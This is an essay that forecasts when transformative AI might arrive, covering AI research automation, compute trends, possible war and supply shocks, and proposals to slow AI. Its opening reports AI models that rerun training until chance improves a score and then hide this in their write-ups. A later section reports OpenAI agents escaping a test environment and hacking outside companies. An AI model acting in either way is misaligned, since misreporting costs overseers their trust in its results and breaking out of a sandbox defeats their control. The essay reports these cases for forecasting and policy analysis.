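An AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could complete a research project alone. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each and asked each to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. It compared the results with a method in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes, which human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

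Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, the part of it that counted under the rules achieved 15%. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and in their write-ups they hid this or mentioned it only in passing. Newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still didn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

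The test covers only one research problem. The comparison is also demanding, because the human method was good enough to publish. Many human projects with the same budget would have failed too. But the misleading write-ups matter whatever the score, because researchers save less time if they have to check every result.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked results. In two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. This result is more relevant to TED-AI than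 to a Superhuman AI Researcher.

Experts who know this evidence still disagree widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* is a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. In it, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Patel expects expert-level AI in every field by 2030 and thinks AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more.

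### How earlier forecasts scored

Most forecasters have recently erred on the slow side. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
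| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
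| AI solves a major open maths problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early, though only slightly. What they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd attributes his own early errors mainly to hedging. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

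This record supports expecting early dates for tasks with clear answers, such as maths and programming, where forecasts missed by the most. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster should also not move a date earlier twice, once because past forecasts were too slow and again because AI is speeding up research, since both corrections partly reflect the same recent acceleration.

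*AI 2027* has done better than most forecasts. According to Todd, the AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, an event it set for April 2027 would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028. Some measures are ahead of the scenario. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues also estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

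### Applying both corrections

The table applies both corrections to the earlier calculation from Grok 4 to show how they interact. The calculation starts from 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute in mid-2025, which grows 10.7-fold a year. The two possible requirements for transformative AI are the medium-horizon and long-horizon medians from Cotra's 2020 report. A pace of 2 means that effective compute has gained twice as many orders of magnitude a year since October 2025 as it otherwise would have. In the columns for slower compute, physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year from 2028 instead of 3.6-fold, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

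| Pace since October 2025 | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, steady compute growth | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, slower compute | 10³⁷ FLOP, steady compute growth | 10³⁷ FLOP, slower compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | late 2030 | end of 2031 | early 2033 | mid-2035 |
| 1.4 | mid-2029 | end of 2029 | early 2031 | mid-2032 |
| 2 | spring 2028 | mid-2028 | mid-2029 | early 2030 |

At the old pace, slower compute growth delays meeting the lower requirement by about a year and the higher one by two. At the doubled pace, it delays meeting the lower requirement by only about a month, because developers would make most of the required progress before 2028. So the compute slowdown matters most to forecasters who doubt METR's estimate or think transformative AI needs much more compute.

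These dates are illustrations based on a constant speed-up from AI. They would be too late if AI sped up research more and more, and too early if a shortage of compute prevented AI researchers from testing their ideas. For example, if the doubled pace lasted only until 2028, the date for the higher requirement with slower compute would move from early 2030 to 2032.

### What would show that compute is binding again

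One sign that a shortage of compute for experiments is limiting progress would be that researchers keep getting faster while their models' rate of improvement stops rising. The same thing would happen if good ideas were running out, but forecasters could separate the two explanations when a developer gets a large amount of new compute. If its progress then speeds up, compute was probably the limit, and if not, a shortage of ideas or feedback is more likely. Forecasters could also compare developers, since a company with ample AI labour but slow compute growth should fall behind if experiments are the bottleneck.

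The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives a more exact test. It predicts that if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the doubling time for time horizons would lengthen from about seven months to fourteen. If horizons kept doubling every four or five months, as they did in 2025, the model would be wrong about labour. Forecasters would need to count compute for experiments as well as training, because a developer could hide a slowdown for a while by moving chips between the two.

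Another sign would be new algorithms that work in small experiments but fail in large training runs. Researchers would then need bigger experiments, each using more of a limited supply of chips. Companies would notice this long before anyone else. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public knows METR's conclusion that none is likely to stop progress over the next year, but not most of the evidence for it. That year ends in November 2027, shortly before the time when OpenAI projected its compute growth would slow.

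## Estimating delay from war, economic shocks and pandemics

The dates calculated so far assume that no war, crash or pandemic interrupts development. To allow for one, a forecaster needs to estimate its annual hazard, which is the chance that it begins in a given year if it has not begun already. The forecaster also needs to estimate how much the disruption would cut some input to AI development, such as chips, money or people, and how long that input would take to recover.

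Published forecasts usually give the chance of an event by some date. If that chance is P over n years and the hazard is constant:

annual hazard = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 40% chance over four years is therefore a hazard of about 12% a year.

### The chance of a conflict over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan is the most studied case because so much chip production is on one island. Vision of Humanity, a website about peace and conflict, puts Taiwan's share of capacity for the most advanced logic chips (processors rather than memory) at 92%. That figure is several years old. TSMC finished building its second Arizona factory in 2025, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, so the share is probably somewhat lower now. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taiwan* (2025) still describes the island as dominant in advanced chips.

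Forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan vary widely. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites the prediction market Manifold, where traders gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Together, these figures imply that if China hasn't invaded by the end of 2027, the chance over the next two years is 19% (15 ÷ 78), or 10% a year. Estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus were lower. In November 2025, respondents to casens's question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a 10% chance by the start of 2028, or about 5% a year.

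A blockade seems more likely than an invasion. In the same month, 90 Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035, or 12–13% a year throughout. An earlier snapshot of Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* showed 30% and 50%. The implied annual risk for the early 2030s therefore doubled, from about 6.5% to 13%. This estimate is only a rough guide because it moved so much and comes from so few forecasters.

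More recent assessments suggest that the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is low now and will rise later. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), the US intelligence community concluded in March that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. An anti-corruption campaign has set back China's military, and Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expect the danger to grow if Taiwan's governing party wins again.

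China's lack of readiness makes an attack on Taiwan less likely but doesn't rule it out. Hõbepappel (2026) notes that Mao sent troops to Korea in 1950, a few months after a civil war, because he thought he had no choice. Hõbepappel still expects no attack in the coming years unless Taiwan declares independence or crosses another of Beijing's red lines.

Forecasters also need to check which events each probability covers. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024), a review of forecasts from 2013 to 2023, found that many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, while forecasters rated the risk of war as low. Seizing a small island would count as force but might not delay chip deliveries.

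It seems reasonable to put the chance of a conflict that stops most of Taiwan's chip exports for months at about 2% in 2027 and 5–10% a year from 2028. This estimate is below the Metaculus figure for blockades because some blockades would be short or would let cargo through. It implies a 16–29% chance of such a conflict by the end of 2030.

### How long chip production would take to recover

*Taiwan war timelines* cites two estimates of the recovery time. In one, other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

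The two estimates describe different losses. Catching up with TSMC means matching its technology, which rivals could do while still making far fewer chips. Twenty months is less than half the four to five years Epoch AI gives for building a new chip factory, so the estimate is plausible only if rivals can use factories they already have.

The 15-year estimate dates from 2022 and assumes that Taiwan's whole chip industry is gone. Other countries would have to spend trillions of dollars replacing its factories and its suppliers of specialised materials, and train engineers to do work that TSMC has kept secret. The loss would also disrupt factories elsewhere, which buy some of those materials from Taiwan. This estimate now looks too pessimistic as a central case, because it predates most of the new American capacity.

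Tom's Hardware reports an intermediate estimate from a Taiwanese government researcher, who thinks one missile hitting the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major factories, could stop iPhone production for about three years.

The length of the delay depends mainly on whether the chip factories survive. Taiwan imports 97.7% of its energy and has only about seven days' reserve of liquefied natural gas, according to Advisorpedia's *Oil Spike and Helium Shortage Put Pressure on AI Chip Production*. A blockade could therefore stop production within weeks without damaging any equipment, and most production could restart some months after shipping resumed. *Taiwan war timelines* predicts that in a shooting war, one side or the other would destroy much of the industry. A forecaster might allow for a delay of six months to a year from a blockade and two to five years from a war, with a small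 chance of a much longer one.

### From a halt in chips to a delay in AI

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would have doubled every nine months, close to its recent rate, and a war stops all new production for 20 months. At the end of the halt, the stock is below its trend by a factor of:

2^(20/9) = 4.7

If factories outside Taiwan kept making chips at a tenth of the previous global rate, the stock would grow by about 15% during the halt and the gap would be about 4.

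The delay to AI can be shorter than the halt, because existing chips still run and researchers still improve their algorithms. Doubling every nine months adds 0.40 orders of magnitude of compute a year. Algorithmic progress at the threefold rate adds 0.48, for a total of 0.88. If algorithms improve as fast as before, the halt costs only the part of progress that comes from new chips:

delay = 20 months × 0.40 ÷ 0.88 = 9 months

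That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, as the model by Whitfill and colleagues assumes. The table therefore includes slower algorithmic progress during the halt. It assumes that training compute grows in line with the chip stock and that both trends return to their old rates afterwards.

| Halt in new chips | Chip stock below trend | Delay if algorithms improve at full speed | Delay at half speed | Delay if algorithms stop improving |
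|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6-fold | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 20 months | 4.7-fold | 9 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 3 years | 16-fold | 16 months | 26 months | 3 years |
| 5 years | 100-fold | 27 months | 44 months | 5 years |

The last row exaggerates the gap, since growth in the chip stock would probably slow within five years anyway.

Developers could also devote more of their existing chips to a single training run. A frontier training run took only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. Raising that share to 12% would make up for the 4.7-fold gap for one run, but it would leave less capacity for customers and other research.

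AI companies might also get more than their usual share of the chips the rest of the world could make. The largest AI chip designers used about 12% of advanced processor production in 2025. If factories outside Taiwan supplied 8% of the 2025 total and AI companies outbid everyone else for it, they would have two-thirds as many processors as they had that year. However, AI companies need more chips now than they did then, and someone would still have to package the chips.

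### What would make the delay longer

The calculation assumes that existing data centers keep running. A government at war might divert their electricity to arms factories or households, which would reduce the compute already in use as well as future growth. Losing a third of the power would reduce compute by about as much as five months of growth in the chip stock adds. Fighting could also spread beyond Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines* considers attacks on data centers and chip factories in both China and the United States, which could leave nobody making advanced chips.

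A war would also damage the economy that pays for AI. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) cites Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would cut world GDP by 5% and a war by 10%. Vision of Humanity puts the first-year loss from a blockade at 2.8%. A SemiWiki forum post describes a confidential 2022 industry report warning that losing Taiwan's chips could reduce US output by 11%. All these figures are modelled, and the two blockade estimates differ by almost a factor of two.

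If investment collapsed while the chip factories were out of action, the two delays would partly overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. Companies cannot buy chips that nobody is making, so a fall in spending during the halt would add little delay. The collapse would add more delay if investors were still unwilling to pay for new factories and data centers after production resumed.

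### The helium shortage of 2026

The Iran war is a real-world test of how much a supply shock slows AI. In early 2026, Iranian strikes halted gas production at Qatar's main industrial complex, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool chips during manufacture. Taiwan looked especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

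Ten weeks into the Iran war, Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*, found that the helium shortage had no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production. The effect on costs was also small, with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries expecting to lose about half a percentage point of its profit margin each quarter. Early warnings had been severe. A consultant quoted in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* compared the shortage to a tsunami that was still a thousand miles offshore.

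The shortage has lasted much longer than that. According to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off in November. One supplier had restricted deliveries to Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, but a chemistry professor Marketplace interviewed had not heard of any plants shutting. AI chip output kept growing, and Google's shipments through Broadcom doubled in the third quarter.

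Chipmakers coped partly because they could afford to pay more than other buyers. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, report that the industry uses about a quarter of the world's helium but is barely affected by the price, and that storage caverns hold more helium than the industry uses in a year. Even at double the usual price, helium makes up less than 1% of production costs. Hutcheson adds that TSMC recycles 80–90% of the helium it uses. Supply also shifted quickly. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, reports that by July all three were getting more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country.

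A 30% cut in helium supply reduced chip production by far less than 30%. The size of a shock matters less than whether there are stocks to draw on, substitutes, or other users who can go without. The supply of AI chips from Taiwan has far fewer of these protections. Nobody stores a year's supply of unused AI chips, and AI companies already buy most of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so they have few other buyers to outbid.

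The war affected energy prices more than it affected helium. Industrial power prices in South Korea, which makes most high-bandwidth memory, rose by 39–55%, according to Advisorpedia. Higher power prices make memory more expensive, but they don't stop factories from running unless power runs short.

### Market crashes and depressions

A stock market crash affects AI mainly by reducing spending. US share prices have roughly halved twice since 2000, in crashes that began in 2000 and 2007, which suggests about a 7% chance of such a crash each year. The chance may be higher for AI companies because they increasingly depend on borrowed money and on revenue they have not yet earned.

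Falls in GDP are a poor guide to how much AI spending would fall. The recession of 2001 was mild, but investment in internet companies collapsed. A forecaster should therefore estimate the cut in AI investment directly and calculate the delay for cuts of several sizes.

A fall in spending causes less delay than a halt in production, because companies still buy some chips. Suppose again that the chip stock would have doubled every nine months, and that each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year. If annual spending stayed flat for two years, the stock would still grow about 3.4-fold, leaving it 1.9 times below trend. If spending fell by half and stayed there, the stock would more than double but end up 2.9 times below trend. If algorithms kept improving at full speed, those gaps would mean delays of about four and six months.

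The delays would keep growing after the two years if spending grew at its old rate from the lower level, because each later year's purchases would be smaller too. They would eventually reach about eight months for flat spending and a year for halved spending. If investors returned quickly and made up for the missed purchases, the delays would shrink. A long depression would be worse, particularly if developers cut research staff and chipmakers cancelled new factories. Factories take years to build, so the resulting chip shortage might appear only after demand had recovered.

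### Pandemics

A pandemic reduces the number of people who can work and interrupts supply chains. The 1918 influenza and Covid-19 were the two deadliest fast-spreading pandemics of roughly the past century, which suggests about a 2% chance of such a pandemic each year. Two events are very little evidence for this estimate, and advances in biotechnology could make future pandemics more likely.

Covid-19 did not noticeably slow AI. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and developers kept increasing the compute in their largest training runs. The pandemic did contribute to a chip shortage. bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* reports that a temporary mismatch between supply and demand was enough to stop car factories and delay smartphone launches. AI used far fewer chips then, so a similar shortage might affect it more today.

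AI researchers can work from home, but chip factories and building sites need workers on site. A pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19 could therefore slow growth in compute before it slowed research. The annual chance of a pandemic that delays AI by more than a few months is probably well under 2%, because Covid-19, the one modern example, had no such effect.

### Export controls

An export control cuts supply to one country rather than to the whole world. In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that China made only about 16% of the chips it used, against a target of 70% by 2025. That figure is old, but such controls could still slow Chinese developers considerably. If the leading developer is in a country that can still buy chips, they would delay the first transformative AI much less.

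Export controls can also spread a shortage. St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that Russia restricted its exports during the helium crisis to protect domestic supply, and Wang reports a temporary Chinese export ban. *Taiwan war timelines* predicts that in a war over Taiwan, the United States would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States might therefore keep its lead in computing power even though both countries would have fewer new chips. A settlement could have the opposite effect if the United States agreed to loosen its controls in return for peace.

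### Whether war or rivalry could speed AI up

Governments at war have paid for technologies that companies would have developed more slowly or not at all. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years. A government that saw AI as decisive could pool several companies' chips and researchers and override objections to new power plants. Pooling would allow much larger training runs even without new chips.

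The best current evidence of acceleration comes from rivalry short of war. According to TechSpot, TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three Arizona plants and, under pressure from the US government, agreed to add four more by 2028. Samsung is spending about $45 billion in Texas. In response to the helium shortage, the US government also classed the gas as a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers.

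Spending on new chip plants in the United States may not bring transformative AI forward. SemiWiki reports that production there often costs over 25% more than in Taiwan, so the same money buys fewer chips. The plants increase total supply only if companies would not have built the same capacity elsewhere. They would make a war over Taiwan less damaging, which is a reason to assume a shorter recovery in forecasts for the 2030s.

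A war that stops Taiwan's exports would be more likely to delay transformative AI than to hasten it. Chips already limit AI companies more than money does, and even with state funding, replacing Taiwan's factories would take years. Rivalry without a war could well bring transformative AI sooner, though nobody has measured by how much. A forecaster could allow for this by slightly raising expected investment in years without a war, while still including the risk of one.

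## Estimating delay from regulation, public opposition and deliberate slowdown

Restrictions on AI differ from most outside shocks, which would be about as likely if AI stopped improving. Voters and legislators react to what AI does and to the data centers that companies build for it, so a forecaster should give regulation an annual hazard that rises as AI improves rather than a fixed one.

Faster progress also leaves less time for a political response. Suppose the annual chance of a serious restriction is 3% if AI improves slowly and 15% if it improves very quickly. If slow progress would take ten years to produce transformative AI, the chance of a restriction before then is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. If fast progress would take eighteen months, the chance is 1 − 0.85^1.5, or 22%. These rates are illustrative, but they show that a much higher annual chance of restriction need not mean a higher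 total chance of delay.

### Leicht's argument that fast progress slows itself

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that AI progress may regulate itself, much as the body regulates its temperature. The faster AI improves and spreads, the more friction it creates, and that friction slows development. He describes three kinds of friction.

The first is strain inside AI companies. A company that grows rapidly to serve its customers needs far more staff for products, legal work and administration, and may lose the culture that produced its breakthroughs. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three effects.

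The second kind of friction comes from the limited supply of chips. Decisions made years earlier largely fix how many chips exist in a given year, so as AI becomes more useful, more of them go to running it instead of improving it. Leicht thinks a government would also have to choose between these uses, since an AI that made its army more effective would need chips to run throughout the force.

The third is public backlash, which he expects to be much stronger when change is sudden. The automation of weaving came quickly and led to violent uprisings, whereas the slower automation of farming gave people time to move and find other work.

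Leicht doesn't turn this into a fixed number of years, and he names several ways the feedback could fail. AI might speed up its own development or help make more chips. Companies might also stop releasing their best models, though he doubts that investors would keep paying without seeing results.

Events in 2026 support the claim that fast progress provokes resistance. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called such incidents a "warning shot." In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published the same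 month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the faster progress since the summer as a reason to slow down.

There is much less evidence that this resistance has slowed AI. METR found that Anthropic's progress accelerated in the same year that opposition grew. If internal strain or a chip shortage was slowing the company, other factors more than offset the effect. METR thought the main one was AI's help with research, which is the exception Leicht thought unlikely.

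Leicht's political forecast was half right. He thought it extremely likely that the Trump administration would crack down if AI disrupted people's lives. Instead, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". But Leicht also thought state governments might act if Washington didn't, and several have, mostly against data centers.

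### Opposition to data centers

Fifty-nine percent of Americans oppose an AI data center in their own community, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026). The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March (Fortune, 2026).

Several organisations count the projects affected. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes projects that opponents blocked or delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a narrower count by Relae, a climate company, which covers only cancellations. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) also counts only cancellations.

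| Period in 2026 | Count by | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| April–June | Data Center Watch | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| July–September | Relae | 16 cancelled | $64 billion |
| July–September | Heatmap | cancelled, number not given | $130 billion |
| January–September | Heatmap | cancelled, number not given | $260 billion |

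Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so the value of the cancelled projects is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Heatmap thinks even its figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The increase in cancellations is clearer, since Relae counted only seven in the same quarter of 2025. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments stopped eleven of the sixteen projects and developers withdrew the other five.

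The share of planned capacity this represents is harder to estimate. The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026, and the $260 billion in cancelled projects is about a third of that. But a cancelled project would have spread its spending over several years, so a third is too high. Amazon's New Carlisle site costs roughly $35 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At that price, the cancelled projects come to about 7 GW, or a sixth of the 45 GW that the Electric Power Research Institute expected AI data centers in the United States to add by 2030. The share would be higher if the announced values leave out chips, and lower if developers build the same capacity elsewhere.

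Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a larger estimate, from the data firm Sightline Climate, that up to half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could be late. About 11 GW of that capacity showed no sign of construction. The estimate covers more than opposition, since shortages of power and grid equipment, which are technical limits, caused some of the delays.

Losing a sixth of new capacity would delay AI very little. If the stock of working chips doubles every nine months and ends up a sixth below trend, it is about ten weeks behind. A shortfall of a third would put it only five months behind, and would delay AI progress by less than that if algorithms kept improving. Opposition would cause a long delay only if it blocked a larger share of new capacity every year, or if it stopped the few very large sites that developers need for the biggest training runs.

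Regulation and public opposition could well delay data center construction later in the decade. Most projects due in 2027 are already under way, but those planned for 2028 and after are more exposed, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026). New York has launched the first statewide moratorium on new very large data centers, and the governor of Texas ordered a pause on grid connections. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists local governments that acted before anyone had proposed a project, including an Arkansas county whose moratorium runs through 2031. States under both parties have passed restrictions, and Planetizen reports that some leading House Democrats want a national moratorium.

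Residents who oppose data centers complain mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land use, so their opposition depends more on how much companies build than on how capable the models are. Rapid AI progress from better algorithms alone might provoke little of this opposition.

### Proposals to slow AI deliberately

A week after OpenAI disclosed its breach, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by early August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

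Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Many of them also have a mild slowdown in mind, which the signatory Dean Ball describes as temporary, with progress still "much faster than even today's rate" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). A forecaster who treated every signature as support for a pause would overestimate the likely delay.

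On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit how quickly AI can improve itself, by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested the government should be able to block training runs or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

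Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. According to Parekh (2026), the company has also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

These waits would cause only a short delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added them to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because every new frontier model has to wait, but shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay kept rising at the same rate, a 90-day wait would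 delay superintelligence by about six months. Amodei's proposed wait would therefore not provide the extra year or two that he wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk.

For a forecast, the plan's chance of becoming law matters more than its philosophy, and the main obstacle to its passage is the White House. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He thinks companies worried about AI should slow down themselves. He prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, to a system of government approval, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

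Sacks has a point about audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. His objection is weaker against the waiting period, because a wait hurts the leading company most and gives the others time to catch up. Slowing down is also risky for a company if its rivals don't, which is why Amodei wants a law. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had answered an earlier version of the objection by saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage.

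The plan has little visible support in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A month earlier, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders.

### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, proposes a stronger measure. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and publish the totals, which independent auditors would verify. Companies would then limit capabilities research to 15% of their compute from January 2027 and move the rest to customers and safety research. Capabilities research includes training new models, running experiments, generating data and running AI systems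 that help with this work.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation with the growth rates used earlier gives a similar answer. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, and the cap cuts that compute by a factor of 4.3. If training shrinks in proportion, the company's training compute immediately falls by 0.63 orders of magnitude.

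Its algorithms also improve more slowly. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting R&D compute 4.3-fold reduces the rate of software progress to 4.3^−0.45, or 52%, of what it was. Before the cap, effective compute grew by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, 0.556 from physical compute and 0.477 from algorithms. Under the cap it grows by 0.556 + 0.52 × 0.477, or 0.80. A milestone that was one year away now takes:

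(1.03 + 0.63) ÷ 0.80 = 2.1 years

It arrives about thirteen months late. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Delay |
|---|---|
| As above | 13 months |
| Algorithms were already improving three times as fast | 12 months |
| AI does all the research, so the cap also cuts research labour 4.3-fold | 18 months |
| Companies start with 40% of compute in capabilities research | 8 months |
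| Companies hide some of the work, and the true share is 30% | 6 months |

Cheating is a serious weakness of the proposal because a company that secretly doubled its allowance would halve the delay. Larsen and Dean accept that the line between capabilities research and other work is hard to draw, and say they are not very confident in any of the proposal's details.

Most of the delay also comes from the initial cut. If a company's total compute grows 3.6-fold a year, 15% of its compute in early 2028 will equal 64% of its compute in January 2027. To keep slowing progress after that, regulators would have to tighten the cap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests adjusting the limits as measured capabilities change.

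Foreign rivals also limit the delay. If one developer outside the agreement is six months behind the leaders, the cap can delay the world's first transformative AI by at most about six months. An international agreement would avoid this, but enforcing it would be difficult because every country would still have its chips and could return to full speed immediately. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that even if a violation were detected within a few days, a country with advanced AI might already have finished its intelligence explosion.

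Better algorithms could also weaken the cap's effect, especially if AI does the research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which compute and research labour can only partly replace each other. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could still make software progress about 30 times faster without more compute. The cap would limit how many AI researchers a company could run, but each might become far more productive.

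Even so, a cap on research compute is a better way to cause a real delay than most of the alternatives. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* compares it with taxes on AI output, data center moratoria and six-month pauses in training, and finds significant drawbacks in all three. Larsen and Dean don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, but they want governments to use it to set up a more lasting agreement.

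### Building AI and using it

Regulation can delay AI's effect on the economy without delaying the technology. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that political and regulatory limits could slow deployment substantially even if capabilities accelerate. They apply this distinction even to AI research, where AI may become able to do the work as well and as cheaply as people while regulation or slow adoption keeps people in the job.

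The main policies affect the two in different ways:

| Policy | Effect on building AI | Effect on using it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days before a model helps with research | delay of four to six months | little, since customers could still have the model |
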